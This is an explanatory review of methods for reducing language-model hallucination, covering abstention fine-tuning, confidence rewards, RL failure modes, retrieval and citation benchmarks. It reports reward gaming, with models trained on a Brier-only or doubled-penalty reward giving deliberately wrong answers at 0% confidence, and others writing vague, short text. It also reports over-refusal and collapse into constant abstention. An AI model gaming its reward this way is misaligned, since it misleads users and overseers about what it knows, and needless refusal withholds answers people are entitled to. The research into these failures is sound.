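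Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar method and notes that without this training the model "would almost never admit to ignorance". Microsoft used GPT-4o to write a correct answer, a refusal, and an impossible variant for each of a set of trivia questions. It then trained Phi-4 on correct answers to the questions the model usually got right, and on refusals for the impossible variants and the questions it usually got wrong.

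Microsoft followed this with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. The pairs ranked the correct answer above a refusal for questions that Phi-4 sometimes got right, and a refusal above the wrong answer for questions it sometimes got wrong. A question with mixed results produced both kinds of pair, so no cut-off was needed to put it in one group or the other. Microsoft expected the training to lower Phi-4's accuracy on SimpleQA. It gave the example of a model going from 6% correct to 3% correct, 3% wrong and 94% refusals.

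### Reducing over-refusal

Cheng and colleagues also tried DPO, which recovered most of the lost answers. Correct answers on TriviaQA rose from 28.6% with supervised fine-tuning alone to 39.3%, while justified refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. The total of the two rose by about three points, so the model got better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it could not. But most of the change came from the model answering more often. On Natural Questions, which they had not trained on, the total fell from 69.9% to 66.5%.

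A newer approach removes questions from the training data when it is unclear whether the model can answer them. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, then fine-tuned only on the quarter of questions where the prediction was most clear-cut. They measured reliability with a score that combines how well a model answers known questions with how well it abstains on unknown ones. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 with this method and 75.0 with R-Tuning. Sampling ten answers per question and keeping only questions with ten right or ten wrong gave 76.2, so nearly half of the gain over R-Tuning was available without using the model's activations.

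An and colleagues also varied the share of known questions among 20,000 training examples. A larger share led to more correct answers but also more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of training cannot eliminate both over-refusal and hallucination at once. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at separating the questions they can answer from those they can't. Cheng and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needlessly refused 11% of all questions, compared with 19% for the smallest Llama 2.

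### When training moves the boundary

"I don't know" labels are based on what the model can answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reports a trial fine-tuning run on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct that used only the MMLU questions the model answered most accurately and confidently. Accuracy improved on 69% of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly less than half the time. Labels fixed before the run would have trained the model to refuse some questions it was about to be able to answer.

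The R-Tuning results are consistent with this. LLaMA-13B answered 42% of the ParaRel questions correctly before fine-tuning and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps largely because it had learned the expected form of answer. Labelling the questions before fine-tuning would therefore have marked at least a quarter of them as unknown even though the model could answer them afterwards. Developers can reduce the problem by doing a trial fine-tuning run first and labelling the questions with the resulting model.

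Later training can also undo abstention. *SEAT* (2025) describes models that admitted ignorance until developers fine-tuned them on unrelated new facts, after which they confidently made up answers. Training for reasoning can have a similar effect. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a finding from AbstentionBench, a set of about 35,000 unanswerable questions, that such training worsened abstention by 24%.

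Doing abstention training last is not a reliable fix either. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned to refuse harmful requests and then to refuse questions whose answers they did not know lost a substantial share of their correct answers, while models trained in the reverse order kept them. A developer has to measure abstention again after every later stage of training.

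### New subjects

Questions about invented subjects are a weak test of whether abstention generalizes. On ALCUNA, whose questions concern artificial entities, Cheng and colleagues' model refused 92% of the questions with prompting alone and 98% after fine-tuning. Real but unfamiliar subjects are harder. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which their model could not have read, and it refused only 34% of them after the basic version of their training.

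An and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA and tested them on three other question sets. R-Tuning Qwen3-8B and simply instructing it to abstain when unsure gave scores within two points of each other on all three. Llama3-8B-Instruct gained a great deal from R-Tuning on science exam questions, where the instruction alone had almost no effect, but little or nothing on the other two sets. Abstention training can also make models refuse questions they could answer. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the best version of An and colleagues' own method cut wrong answers from 29% to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 56%.

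*Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) also found that supervised training for honesty often generalizes poorly. *KARL* argues that this happens because the model memorizes refusal patterns and does not learn the limits of its own knowledge. Both papers propose RL methods instead. But Yang and colleagues also used supervised training, on the same 8,000 questions, when they added confidence statements to known answers, and this raised refusals on questions about the 2023 papers from 34% to 80–87%. Those versions refused only 4–5% of a matching set of 1,000 questions that the model probably could answer. Some of the poor transfer therefore comes from labels that reduce ten samples to a yes or a no.

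## Rewards that make abstaining better than guessing

In reinforcement learning (RL), the scores for each kind of response shape which questions the model declines, so a developer does not have to choose those questions in advance. The usual scheme for maths and question answering gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

### The case against accuracy-only grading

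Most work on better scores starts from the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which revises the OpenAI preprint of September 2025.

The argument begins with a theorem that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains no errors and plenty of abstentions. The errors result from calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies, because a base model that never erred would have to be badly calibrated.

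Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out letter by letter, counts them reliably. Fixing mistakes like this one takes a better model and has little to do with abstention.

Later training could remove the guessing, but the usual grading rewards it. Suppose a model does not know the birthdays of 1,000 people. If it guesses a date each time, it will get two or three right by luck and about 997 wrong. Accuracy-only grading gives it two or three points for guessing and no points for admitting that it doesn't know. A guess with any chance q of being right earns q points on average and an abstention earns 0, so abstaining is never the best response.

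Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 10, and its guidelines may still score "I don't know" lower than a passable answer with invented details. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so the models they release also favor guessing.

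The *Nature* version adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy would reject it. The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, a format they call an *open rubric*. With this format, the method raised every model's score at all four error penalties tested, including zero, where the model had to pick the better of its two answers.

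### Objections

Kalai and colleagues argue that no model, whatever its size, can avoid hallucination by always being right, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

The preprint's counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable is a program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and writes "I don't know" to everything else. The example doesn't show how many correct answers a useful model would lose by abstaining.

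Some benchmarks already penalize wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these few tests have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to adopt open rubrics.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that pressure to do well on benchmarks causes released models to guess. The proof concerns the best way to take a test, and the experiment concerns which method a score favors, but neither measures how much of the guessing comes from that pressure. A developer can also resist the pressure, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains on about half of SimpleQA and scores slightly below its predecessor on accuracy. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that RL with a 1-or-0 reward removes abstention, because researchers have trained models that way and counted how often they abstained.

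Kalai and colleagues concede that grading responses only as right, wrong or abstained is crude. These grades do not reflect the size of an error or give credit for partial answers such as "some time in autumn". In their theory, a biography or long report with one false detail counts as an error, just like one with twenty.

### The penalty that sets a threshold

Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer has a chance q of being right, answering scores on average

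q − (1 − q)L

This is above zero when q > L/(1 + L). To make the model answer only above a chosen confidence threshold t, a developer sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, a mistake that the *Nature* version corrects. With a penalty of 2, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so anyone who copied the preprint's value into a reward trained for a looser standard than intended.

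An equivalent version gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A model with probability q of being right scores q on average by answering, so answering beats abstaining when q > t. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version in prompts because it is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

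They also want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering. If a test doesn't state its penalty for mistakes, a cautious model scores better at some penalties and a bolder one at others. Stating the penalty lets one model, in principle, score best at all of them by answering more freely when the penalty is low.

The rule produces good decisions only if the model can estimate q and acts on the estimate. In the *Nature* experiment, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the two-answer method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

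### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Training with one fixed penalty produces a model suited to one level of risk. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single model that works at any confidence threshold. Their model always answers and states a confidence p, and software withholds the answer if p is below the user's threshold.

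The reward for this comes from averaging the threshold rule over all thresholds. Take the scores 1, t and 0 for correct, abstained and wrong. Doubling each and subtracting 1 gives 1, 2t − 1 and −1, which changes no decision. A model that states confidence p answers at every threshold up to p and abstains at every threshold above it. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a correct answer scores on average

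∫₀ᵖ 1 dt + ∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = p + (p − p²) = 2p − p²

and a wrong answer scores

−p + (p − p²) = −p²

If the answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected score is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence p equals its chance q of being right, which makes the reward a *proper scoring rule*. If the model's guess at Marrowby's birth year has a 4% chance of being right, stating 4% scores 0.0016 on average and stating 95% scores about −0.83. The highest possible average score, q², rises with q, so the model also gains by getting more answers right.

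The same reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. According to *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Damani and colleagues had proposed this reward as RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on SimpleQA, which doesn't test maths. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last column gives the probability that the model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance.

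| Test and model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME, original 4B model | 29.1% | 0.63 | 72% |
| BeyondAIME, RL with a right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 79% |
| BeyondAIME, RL with the confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 90% |
| BeyondAIME, GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 71% |
| SimpleQA, original 4B model | 6.2% | 0.82 | 56% |
| SimpleQA, RL with the confidence reward | 5.8% | 0.46 | 70% |
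| SimpleQA, GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 84% |

On maths, the confidence reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The small model also ranked its answers better than GPT-5 did, but it had trained on that kind of problem, while GPT-5 was only prompted for its confidence.

Some of the skill carried over to factual questions, but the model was still far too confident. With a 50% confidence cut-off, it would have answered 40% to 46% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with at least 80% before training. Wu and colleagues correctly describe its calibration error on SimpleQA as similar to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45), but both models are poorly calibrated on this test.

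The method can also be applied to single steps of a solution. The model states its confidence in each step, and training treats the lowest as its confidence in the whole answer, which pushes the model to give its lowest confidence to the weakest step. On BeyondAIME, the chance that it gave a correct step higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 62% to 79%. Training did not require anyone to label the steps, so the method might also work for longer answers, but it was tested only on maths.

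Results for RLCR on factual questions depend on the model. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, compared it with right-or-wrong RL, training on maths and on questions about supplied passages. Their score gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over ten values of the threshold t from 0 to 0.9. On SimpleQA Verified, RLCR raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from −0.21 to −0.09. The score of a 30-billion-parameter version stayed at −0.31, although its average over eight benchmarks rose from 0.20 to 0.24.

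### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to a confidence reward can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, with nothing added for a correct answer, a model gets the top score of 0 by writing something wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way, and its accuracy fell to about zero on all four of their question sets.

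Adding a point for correctness fixes this only if the calibration penalty is not too large. If the Brier penalty is doubled, an honest model with chance q of being right scores 2q² − q on average. This is negative when q is below a half, so on hard questions the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero. Tan and colleagues tested this on reading questions with some of the passages removed. Accuracy on the hard questions was 21.0% with a right-or-wrong reward, 20.3% with the RLCR reward and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. On a harder set of maths problems, the doubled penalty brought accuracy close to zero.

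Some of these models ended up writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which can look like honest abstention. A developer can catch the problem by making the model answer every question and checking whether accuracy has dropped.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards under which a model always does best by reporting its confidence honestly, but which punish overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. As expected, models trained with rewards that were softer on overconfidence were more overconfident, and the right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfidence. The choice of reward can also affect accuracy. The reward that was harshest on overconfidence cut accuracy on the easier problems of the harder maths set from 53% to 33%.

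### Checking whole answers against retrieved text

Confidence rewards need questions with known answers. For open-ended requests, such as writing a biography, developers need another way to detect errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), which uses retrieved web pages to check answers during training.

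1. Choose real user requests that call for facts, and save up to ten relevant web pages for each.
2. Have the model in training write a response.
3. Find the passages in the saved pages that are closest to the response.
4. Ask a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whether anything in the response contradicts them.
5. Give the response 1 if there is no contradiction and 0 if there is any.

An "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. This corresponds to t = 1 in the abstention-credit version of the threshold rule, and a model that followed the reward alone would have no reason to give any answer it was less than certain of. A second term in the training objective, the *KL penalty*, prevents this by penalizing the model for drifting away from its original behavior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The model can then raise its reward with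 the least drift by keeping its correct answers and changing the wrong ones.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prompt invited the model to say "I don't know" both before and after training. Chen and colleagues report the wrong answers and the accuracy when answering. The other figures can be calculated from these two.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
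|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49.4% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and answered 18% of all the questions correctly. If it had declined the same share at random, it would have answered only about 10% correctly, so it was choosing well which questions to decline. When Chen and colleagues made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten facts. But when it was free to abstain, three out of five answers it gave were wrong. The paper's abstract reports "44.4%" fewer incorrect answers on PopQA, which is the fall in percentage points and amounts to a 62% reduction in wrong answers.

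In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Another reward, based on the share of supported claims, also reduced errors, but the trained model began to make vaguer, safer statements. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, whereas with Binary RAR it was 53.9%. When Chen and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the model learned to write very short responses that made few claims that could be contradicted.

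### What ordinary RL does to abstention

RL with a right-or-wrong reward can make a model abstain less, an effect researchers call the *hallucination tax*. *KARL* (2026) shows this effect on Natural Questions and proposes a reward that adapts to what the model knows. The method uses GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

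If at least one answer in the group sampled for a question is correct, KARL treats the question as known and gives correct answers +1 and wrong answers or abstentions −1. If none is correct, it gives abstentions +1 and wrong answers −1. This adaptive reward lets the boundary between known and unknown questions change as the model learns, unlike the fixed labels of supervised fine-tuning. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward so that the model learns to recall more. In the second, all questions use the adaptive reward.

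| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, invited to abstain | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| RL, 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| RL, +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

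RL with a right-or-wrong reward removed abstention from both models. Llama had rarely abstained, and its wrong answers fell because it recalled more. A third of Qwen's responses changed from abstentions to guesses, and its wrong answers rose by 18.5 points. This training therefore increases wrong answers most in a model that already abstains often.

KARL gave more correct answers than the original model and far fewer wrong ones. Compared with the fixed +1, 0 and −1 reward (the threshold rule at t = 0.5, which a method called TruthRL also uses), KARL gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so which is better depends on how harmful wrong answers are. On Llama, KARL is better unless a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. On Qwen the limit is 0.75 times, so the fixed reward is better even when the harm and the good are equal.

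Models trained with KARL probably give some of their wrong answers because KARL counts a question as known if even one sampled answer is correct. With eight samples, a question that the model gets right one time in ten counts as known 57% of the time, and the reward then penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer.

KARL transferred well to new subjects. Although the Llama version was trained only on Natural Questions, its correct answers on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, rose from 55.8% to 57.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%.

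The order of the stages matters because RL can only reinforce behavior the model still shows. When the researchers used the right-or-wrong reward for the whole first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage then had no abstentions to reward, and the final model abstained on 0% of questions.

### Collapse into constant abstention

A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model abstain on every question. In KARL's experiments with the +1, 0 and −1 reward and small batches of 64, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining scored above the average. Once every response in a group was an abstention, all had the same score, so none was reinforced over the others.

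Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze why a model that almost never answers does not recover. In their analysis, each training step pushes on the decision to answer with a strength proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers a question. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers once in a hundred. At that point, training has almost no answers to score. The KL penalty's pull back towards the model's original behavior shrinks by the same factor.

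Their proof assumes that the model would lose points by answering everything, which happens whenever its average chance of being right is below t. It also assumes that questions share the parameters that decide between answering and abstaining. Training on the many questions the model gets wrong then pushes it to abstain on those it could answer. If each question had its own parameters, the model would learn the right decision for most of them. The proof covers simplified models and does not strictly apply to an ordinary language model, but Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, it was refusing questions it could still solve.

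The average reward starts below zero because of the penalties for wrong answers and rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the usual training chart looks like steady improvement. A developer who also plots coverage will see the share of questions answered collapse.

One approach takes abstention out of the model's choices during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule. After training, software withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, so the product has to read the model's stated confidence and act on it. Wu and colleagues use this design, and Che and colleagues found that it raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

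### Models that abstain but ignore the threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in the prompt so that one model could serve users with different tolerance for error. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to follow such thresholds directly before turning to stated confidence. They drew a random threshold for each maths problem, put the rule in the prompt and scored the answer accordingly. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and it refused too often even when the prompt set the penalty to zero.

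Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar failure in models without this kind of training. The study tested 12 versions of four open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Without the line, the same change in threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

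The models responded to the option to abstain but hardly at all to the threshold. Moon also compared their decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should not answer it at 0.9, yet on up to 40% of the questions, one model made decisions that no consistent use of the rule could produce.

The models may have failed because they could not estimate their chances of being correct. Moon tested this by showing them their own answer and the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain under the rule. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037, so they largely ignored the rule even when given the probability. Larger models may do better, since the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds.

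He and colleagues traced the training failure to how GRPO normalizes scores. After subtracting the group's average score, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If two of eight responses abstain and six are wrong, each wrong answer scores −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same values in both cases, 1.73 for each abstention and −0.58 for each wrong answer, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training. The size matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups are rare. Che and colleagues also report that once a model answers less than once per group, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 0.5 regardless of what the developer chose.

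He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties, which would otherwise dominate training. In their 4-billion-parameter model, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy when answering from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Models trained with the normal division barely responded to the threshold. The 4-billion-parameter model responded smoothly even to steps of one percentage point, but at the strictest setting its accuracy was still nine points below the level it was supposed to guarantee.

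The method helped much less with obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the 30-billion-parameter model answered 8.3% of questions correctly when it had to answer them all. Across the thresholds above zero, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer works out to roughly 9%. It declined more questions than a model trained with ordinary RL, but it hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. He et al. suggest that errors on such questions mostly come from missing knowledge, which leaves few correct answers for a threshold to pick out.

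## Giving the model sources to answer from

Of the four methods, only retrieval can supply a fact that the model never stored. In the last section, developers used retrieved web pages only to grade a model's responses during training, but they more often give the pages to the model to read. They call this *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), and it usually has five steps.

1. Form a query. Software passes on the user's question as it stands, or the model writes its own search request.
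2. Choose passages. A search engine, or a search through the developer's own files, returns candidates, and software keeps a few of them.
3. Place the passages in the prompt alongside the question.
4. Answer. The model writes its reply from the whole prompt.
5. Cite. The model attaches a source to each claim.

FreshPrompt, an early method of this kind, puts organized search results in the prompt without changing the model. It produced the 47-point rise in GPT-4's strict accuracy on FreshQA. FreshQA suits retrieval well because it includes facts that change, and a model with fixed weights will miss many of those however good it is.

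Huang describes three changes to the prompt that help to show which step caused a wrong answer.

| Change to the prompt | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a passage known to be correct | The answer becomes right | The query or the choice of passages was at fault |
| Insert a passage known to be correct | The answer stays wrong | The model fails to use what is in the prompt |
| Replace the passage with a plausible false one | The answer stays the same | The model is answering from its weights |
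| Move the passage to another place in the prompt | The answer changes | The model misses text in some positions |

A developer has to run these tests over many questions, since a model's answer can also vary between samples for reasons unrelated to the passage.

### Finding the right document

The user's question works as a search query when it names both the subject and the fact wanted, as "When was Tilda Marrowby born?" does. A question like "When did the man who taught Tilda Marrowby bookbinding die?" can fail as a query because the document with the answer may never mention her. The system first has to find the teacher's name and then search for him. Methods such as Self-Ask and ReAct do this by letting the model write a smaller question, read the results and search again. But if the first search returns the teacher of a different Marrowby, every later search will be about the wrong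 man, and the final answer will look well researched even though it is wrong.

Some systems have the model draft an answer first, then use the draft as the search query. A draft contains more words that might match the right document than the question does, but it also contains the model's guesses. If the draft wrongly gives Marrowby's birth year as 1862, the search may favor a page about someone else born that year.

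Scoring the passages separately from the answers, as Huang recommends, exposes both kinds of failure.

### Whether the passages are enough

A retrieved page can be on the right subject and still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and its passages as having *sufficient context* if the passages contain enough information for some plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a newsletter that misprints Marrowby's birth year as 1874 is still sufficient for a question about that year. This makes the label usable in a live system, where nobody has the correct answer to compare with. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passages add that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

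A language model can apply the definition fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for a simple check of whether the reference answer appears in the text.

Joren and colleagues then labelled three popular question sets. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, the dataset's own passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. A low score on Musique may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model reads. Raising the limit on the supplied text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens barely changed the share of questions with sufficient context.

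Models still gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, and in most of those tests they did so more often than they abstained. Better search alone would not remove these errors. When the context was insufficient, the strongest models were right on 35–62% of questions. They had stored some of those answers, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Sometimes a passage supplied part of the answer and the model recalled the rest. For example, one question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages listed the cast, but the model had to recall the role. A system that refuses whenever the passages are insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

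### When passages discourage abstention

In the same experiments, models abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Many abstentions became correct answers, which is the purpose of retrieval, but many others became wrong answers. With retrieval, the models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any context may raise a model's confidence. Gemini's drop probably exaggerates the effect, because a model that abstains on every question is likely reacting to something in its instructions.

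One remedy tested was fine-tuning on examples with "I don't know" as the target, including a version that relabelled only the questions with insufficient context. The fine-tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, and one of them, Mistral 3, abstained more than before but gave fewer correct answers.

The second remedy added a small separate classifier and left the model unchanged. The classifier combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and software withheld answers that scored below a threshold. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by over 10% for Gemma 27B on HotPotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions, when the threshold was strict. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same set, the gain was over 5% when about 70% of questions were answered. Accuracy did not improve for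 Gemma on Musique, where the model got only 18.4% of questions right and its own estimate already identified most of the errors.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones can do very well when the answer is missing. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) reports results for 204 questions that test whether a model invents evidence for a metric that a long document does not contain. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%.

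Instructions can greatly affect how often a model makes up facts that its sources lack. *Calling the AI bluff*, a small test run in September 2026 by Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI agents, had models extract facts from web pages. Each page came in two versions that differed by one row, so only one contained the answer. Both contained a decoy, such as an old price when the question asked for the current one. Across 16 models, the share of missing facts that the models made up fell from 70.7% to 20.2% when the prompt included the sentence "Do not guess." Claude Sonnet 5 made up 24 of 36 missing facts without that sentence and 5 of 36 with it.

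The paired pages are a good design because the two versions are otherwise identical. But the marketplace ran each model only once, on a few dozen pages, and scored only the pages where the fact was missing. The result therefore doesn't show how often the added sentence made a model leave out a fact that was on the page. Abstention training also causes this kind of over-refusal.

### Old pages, false pages and the model's memory

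A passage can contain enough information to answer a question and still be wrong. It may be out of date, contain an error, or conflict with another passage or with what the model has stored. FreshPrompt has this weakness because the search results it puts in the prompt can be stale or misleading.

Researchers study such conflicts by giving a model a false passage and seeing which answer it writes. The result depends on how they make the passage. In some experiments they replaced a name in a real passage, and in others they had a model write a coherent account supporting the wrong answer. Models followed the coherent accounts very readily when they had no other source, and the researchers attributed part of the difference between the two methods to how persuasive the evidence was. A developer who tests with name swaps may therefore underestimate how easily a well-written false page would mislead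 the model.

A model that repeats a false passage is not at fault if the user asked what the document contains. For a question about the present, the model should prefer the most recent reliable source, so the system has to keep each passage's date and the model has to use it.

*Context-aware decoding* is a more aggressive approach that makes the model rely more on the passage. It computes the probability of each next token with and without the passage, then favors the tokens that the passage made more likely. This helps when the model would otherwise ignore a correct passage. But if the passage has the wrong date, the method may favor that date, making the answer more faithful to the source but less accurate.

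Counting sources does not settle a conflict either. Five web pages that give 1862 for Marrowby may all have copied one family-history site, and several answers sampled from one model may repeat one stored mistake. ASTUTE RAG, a method that Huang reviews, labels each passage with its origin and keeps retrieved passages separate from text the model wrote from memory. It then groups the claims that agree and has the model resolve the rest, with the labels provided. The labels alone raised accuracy by only 0.6 points overall, with a 2.1-point gain on Natural Questions and a 0.7-point loss on TriviaQA. Labeling a claim's origin may not be enough for a model to judge whether the source is reliable.

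### Checking the citations

Citations let readers check each claim against its source. But a model can cite a real paper that doesn't contain the claim, and this is hard to notice without reading the paper.

Short questions are no longer a good test of how well models answer from sources. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the highest possible score because some of the test's questions are faulty. Vectara, which runs a public hallucination leaderboard, replaced its original dataset because models' scores had clustered near the top.

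*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Of the 250 legal questions, 200 come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the reliability of leading AI tools for legal research. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

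In the first three subjects, software takes up to five claims from each response and looks for the source cited for each one. It opens the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if the reference is wrong or the source does not support what the model wrote. In programming, a whole response fails if it contains a single invented package, function or argument.

| Share of claims or responses that failed | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
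|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
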